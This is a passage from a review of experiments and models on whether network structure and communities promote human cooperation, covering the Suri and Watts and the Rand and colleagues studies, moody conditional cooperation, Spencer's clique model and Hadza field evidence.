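Suri and Watts ran 30 more games in which a computer played four of the 24 positions and either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. They placed these positions so that nearly every person had exactly one of them as a neighbour. People contributed more when that neighbour gave everything and less when it gave nothing, a pattern called conditional cooperation.

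The effect was about as large on the random network as in the cliques. Triangles made neighbours behave more alike, but generous members kept their cliques' contributions up while free-riders pulled theirs down, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Whether a dense community helps therefore depends on how cooperative its members are at the start.

In another 20 games, the computer played two adjacent pairs of constant contributors, so that some people were two steps from the nearest pair. These people gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in games without computer players. This weakens the argument that links between communities let cooperation spread, because a link that carries cooperation to one person does little if that person's other neighbours don't respond. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*,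 did find that cooperation spread between neighbours in fairly fixed networks, but selfish behaviour spread too.

People next to two constant contributors gave less than people next to one, though more than people next to none. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity nearby encourages free-riding. They advise spreading planted cooperators across many groups, which requires no change to the links.

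### Prisoner's dilemmas on fixed networks

Most other experiments vary the network but not its communities. In Cassar (2007), groups of 18 people played 80 rounds on three kinds of network, with four neighbours per person on average. The networks were a ring in which each person was linked to the two nearest players on each side, the same ring with a few links moved at random (a "small world"), and a random network. A ring has no natural communities, so the experiment tests clustering and shortcuts.

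According to Suri and Watts's detailed comparison, cooperation was lower on the small world than on the other two networks. (Their introduction gives the opposite result, but the comparison cites Cassar's own table.) They doubt that the network caused the gap, because it was already there in the first 20 rounds and hardly changed afterwards, and because the statistical effects of clustering and path length disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between sessions.

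Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the effect of hubs on a much larger scale. They recruited 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools and had 625 play on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Players earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise, so T was about 1.43.

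Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent on both networks, and the two curves were almost identical. In simulations with the same temptation to defect, hubs usually raise cooperation a great deal. The students saw their neighbours' payoffs per link, which hid the hubs' large total payoffs. But this can't fully explain the result, because neither total nor per-link payoffs seemed to matter to the students. A player's next move did not depend on how much higher the other strategy's payoffs were among their neighbours.

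The researchers ran each network only once, so chance may have affected the results. *Evolution of cooperation in networks with well connected cooperators* (2024) points out that cooperative people may happen to land in well-connected positions. The experiment provides little evidence about communities because neither network was built around them.

### When a fixed network helps

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that earlier experiments had used payoffs under which theory predicts that cooperation will fail. They arranged people on rings with k neighbours each. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour so that each neighbour received b points, and everyone saw their neighbours' moves and payoffs.

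In a laboratory game with 109 students, two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds, but it declined when the researchers reshuffled positions every round. They then recruited 1,163 people online and tried ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours, in sessions of about 24 people. Cooperation stabilised when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours and kept declining otherwise. With 24 players, the exact thresholds are 2.2, 5.5 and 11 for two, four and six neighbours, and they divide the nine combinations the same way as the simpler rule.

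The experiment by Rand and colleagues is the best evidence that a fixed network can help people cooperate, but all its networks were rings, so it supports having few neighbours, not having communities. Rand and colleagues also offer an explanation that involves no copying. When the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is above the number of neighbours k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the cost of cooperating, so people who only want to avoid a loss can keep cooperating.

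Rand and colleagues' explanation of the earlier failures is convincing for most of the experiments, including that of Suri and Watts. (They put that experiment's benefit-to-cost ratio at 2.67, which is right for four neighbours; with five it is 3.3. Both ratios are too low to meet the condition.) It doesn't explain the result with the Spanish students, whose payoffs met the condition. Rand and colleagues suggest that high-school students may have experimented more, and note that there was only one run per network.

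The obvious next test would combine the two designs by using the five networks of Suri and Watts with a benefit-to-cost ratio well above 7.9, which none of the experiments described here does. If communities still made no difference where cooperation can last, there would be a much stronger case that they have no effect on cooperation among people.

*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (Melamed et al., 2018) provides the strongest experimental support for keeping links inside communities. The researchers placed 2,675 people in clustered or random networks, where links were either fixed or could be dropped and replaced. Clustered networks had more cooperation than random ones, but only when the links were fixed. According to *Want people to work together?* (Crane, 2018), a university press release about the study, each game had 16 rounds and about 25 players,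 and a player could give up 50 units to give another player 100.

The benefit-to-cost ratio was 2, too low for the copying theory to predict stable cooperation among people with two or more neighbours. Clustering must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps because conditional cooperators in a cluster meet fewer defectors. The experiment compared networks that differed in clustering, so it can't separate the effect of triangles from that of communities.

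Cooperation was also as high in fixed networks as in changing ones when participants could choose a separate move for each partner. Nearly all the other experiments required people to make the same move towards all their neighbours, so punishing one defector meant punishing every cooperating neighbour too.

### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had people play on a lattice with eight neighbours each, and found a pattern that later experiments also found. Players who cooperated in the last round are more likely to do so again if many neighbours cooperated. Players who defected mostly ignore what their neighbours did, or exploit it. The researchers called this moody conditional cooperation because the response depends on the player's own last move. Some people nearly always cooperated, and others nearly always defected.

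Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues saw the same behaviour on both of their networks, among players with two, three and four neighbours. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) reports a separate model in which simulated players behaved as people had in experiments. In that model, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

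A short calculation shows how little the network can do under this rule. In the first experiment of Grujić and colleagues, people cooperated after cooperating with a probability of roughly 0.4 if no neighbour had cooperated and 0.7 if all had. After defecting, the probability was roughly 0.2, which the calculation treats as constant. Let c be the share of people who cooperate, and x the average share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours. When c has settled,

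c = 0.2(1 − c) + c(0.4 + 0.3x), so c = 0.2/(0.8 − 0.3x)

All that a network can change in this formula is x:

| Share of a cooperator's neighbours who cooperate (x) | Cooperation level (c) |
|---|---|
| None | 25 per cent |
| The same as in the whole population | 28 per cent |
| Half | 31 per cent |
| All | 40 per cent |

Even perfect sorting, with cooperators meeting only each other, would raise cooperation by just 12 percentage points, and moving links could achieve only part of that. Nobody looks at payoffs here, so a community's high payoffs can't lead outsiders to cooperate, as they can in the copying models.

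The calculation assumes that everyone follows the same average rule, although people differ. Its numbers come from one game and can change with the payoffs. In the online games of Rand and colleagues, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 14.1 per cent of the time when b/c was at most k and 5.1 per cent of the time when b/c was greater than k.

Clusters of cooperators also tend to break up at their edges. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a partly empty grid while playing the prisoner's dilemma. Clusters formed but dissolved within a few rounds because cooperators at the boundary stopped tolerating defectors. This is a reason to give a community few outside links, at least where the outsiders defect.

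### Can communities protect conditional cooperators?

The experiments mostly began with many people defecting. *Clustered Networks Protect Cooperation Against Catastrophic Collapse* (Spencer, 2018) instead models how communities affect a population that already cooperates. Everyone cooperates at first and continues as long as at least a fixed share of their neighbours do. A random group of players then defects for six rounds before returning to the common rule. Cooperation counts as collapsed if it ends below 15 per cent.

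The networks began as separate cliques of ten. Each link had a given probability of having one end moved to a random player, so the total number of links stayed the same. As more links moved out of the cliques, a smaller shock was enough to destroy cooperation. The same happened on a network of 1,421 Norwegian company directors, where two directors were linked if they sat on a board together.

Clustering protected cooperation only above a critical level, which depended on the share of cooperating neighbours that players required. With five cliques, the critical clustering coefficient was about 0.35 when players required 60 per cent of their neighbours to cooperate, and about 0.75 when they required 80 per cent. When players required very few cooperating neighbours, clustering gave no protection.

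Spencer argues that this explains the result of Suri and Watts. About 45 per cent of the players in that experiment began as defectors, and the outcome would fit a rule that players need four-fifths of their neighbours to cooperate. In a clique of six, where each player has five neighbours, that rule tolerates one defector but not two. The chance that a clique has at most one defector is 89 per cent if a tenth of the players defect, and 16 per cent if 45 per cent do. On a large random network with five neighbours each, a six-round shock of 10 per cent is enough for defection to spread to nearly everyone. So the cliques would have a large advantage after a small shock, but only about one clique in six would survive the large one, and that advantage could easily fail to show up in four games.

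The null result is therefore compatible with a real benefit of communities, but this isn't evidence for one. To test for the benefit, an experiment would have to establish cooperation first and then introduce a few defectors. Spencer's procedure also changes how many neighbours players have and breaks up triangles along with communities, so even in the model, communities may not be the only cause of the benefit.

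Spencer makes a similar objection to the experiment with Spanish students, where 35 to 40 per cent defected in the first round. The lattice had no triangles, and Spencer estimates that the other network's clustering coefficient was at most about 0.4. If clustering helps demanding players only at higher levels, the experiment could not have detected the effect on either network.

### Reputation and evidence from the field

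Communities could also help people cooperate by spreading news of who defects. David-Barrett (2023), in *Clustering drives cooperation on reputation networks, all else fixed*, modelled this while holding constant the number of players and each player's number of neighbours. He found that differences in clustering determined how cooperative a network was, which is a direct argument against moving links out of communities.

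Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, tested whether reputation promotes cooperation by having 156 people play repeated two-person prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some learned only the outcomes of their own games, while others learned the outcomes of all games in their group. The extra information did not promote cooperation. The experiment varied information rather than links, so it tests one way a dense group might help cooperation, and only in small groups.

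In 2012, Apicella and colleagues did a field study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, using public goods games and maps of social ties. According to Jiang and Perc's summary, donations varied a lot between camps but little within them, and people who cooperated were more likely to be linked to each other, including across camps.

This pattern fits several explanations. Camp members may influence one another, cooperators may choose each other as friends and campmates, or a camp's circumstances may affect everyone in it. The placement of links would be a cause of cooperation only if the first explanation holds. Because the Hadza choose many of their own ties, the data don't show what would happen if someone else moved them.

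In *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change and Mixing*, Smith and colleagues (2018) followed a hunter-gatherer population over time and found that cooperators continued to live among other cooperators, although people often moved between camps. Frequent contact between communities therefore need not break up groups of cooperators when people can choose where to live or adapt to the habits of a new camp.
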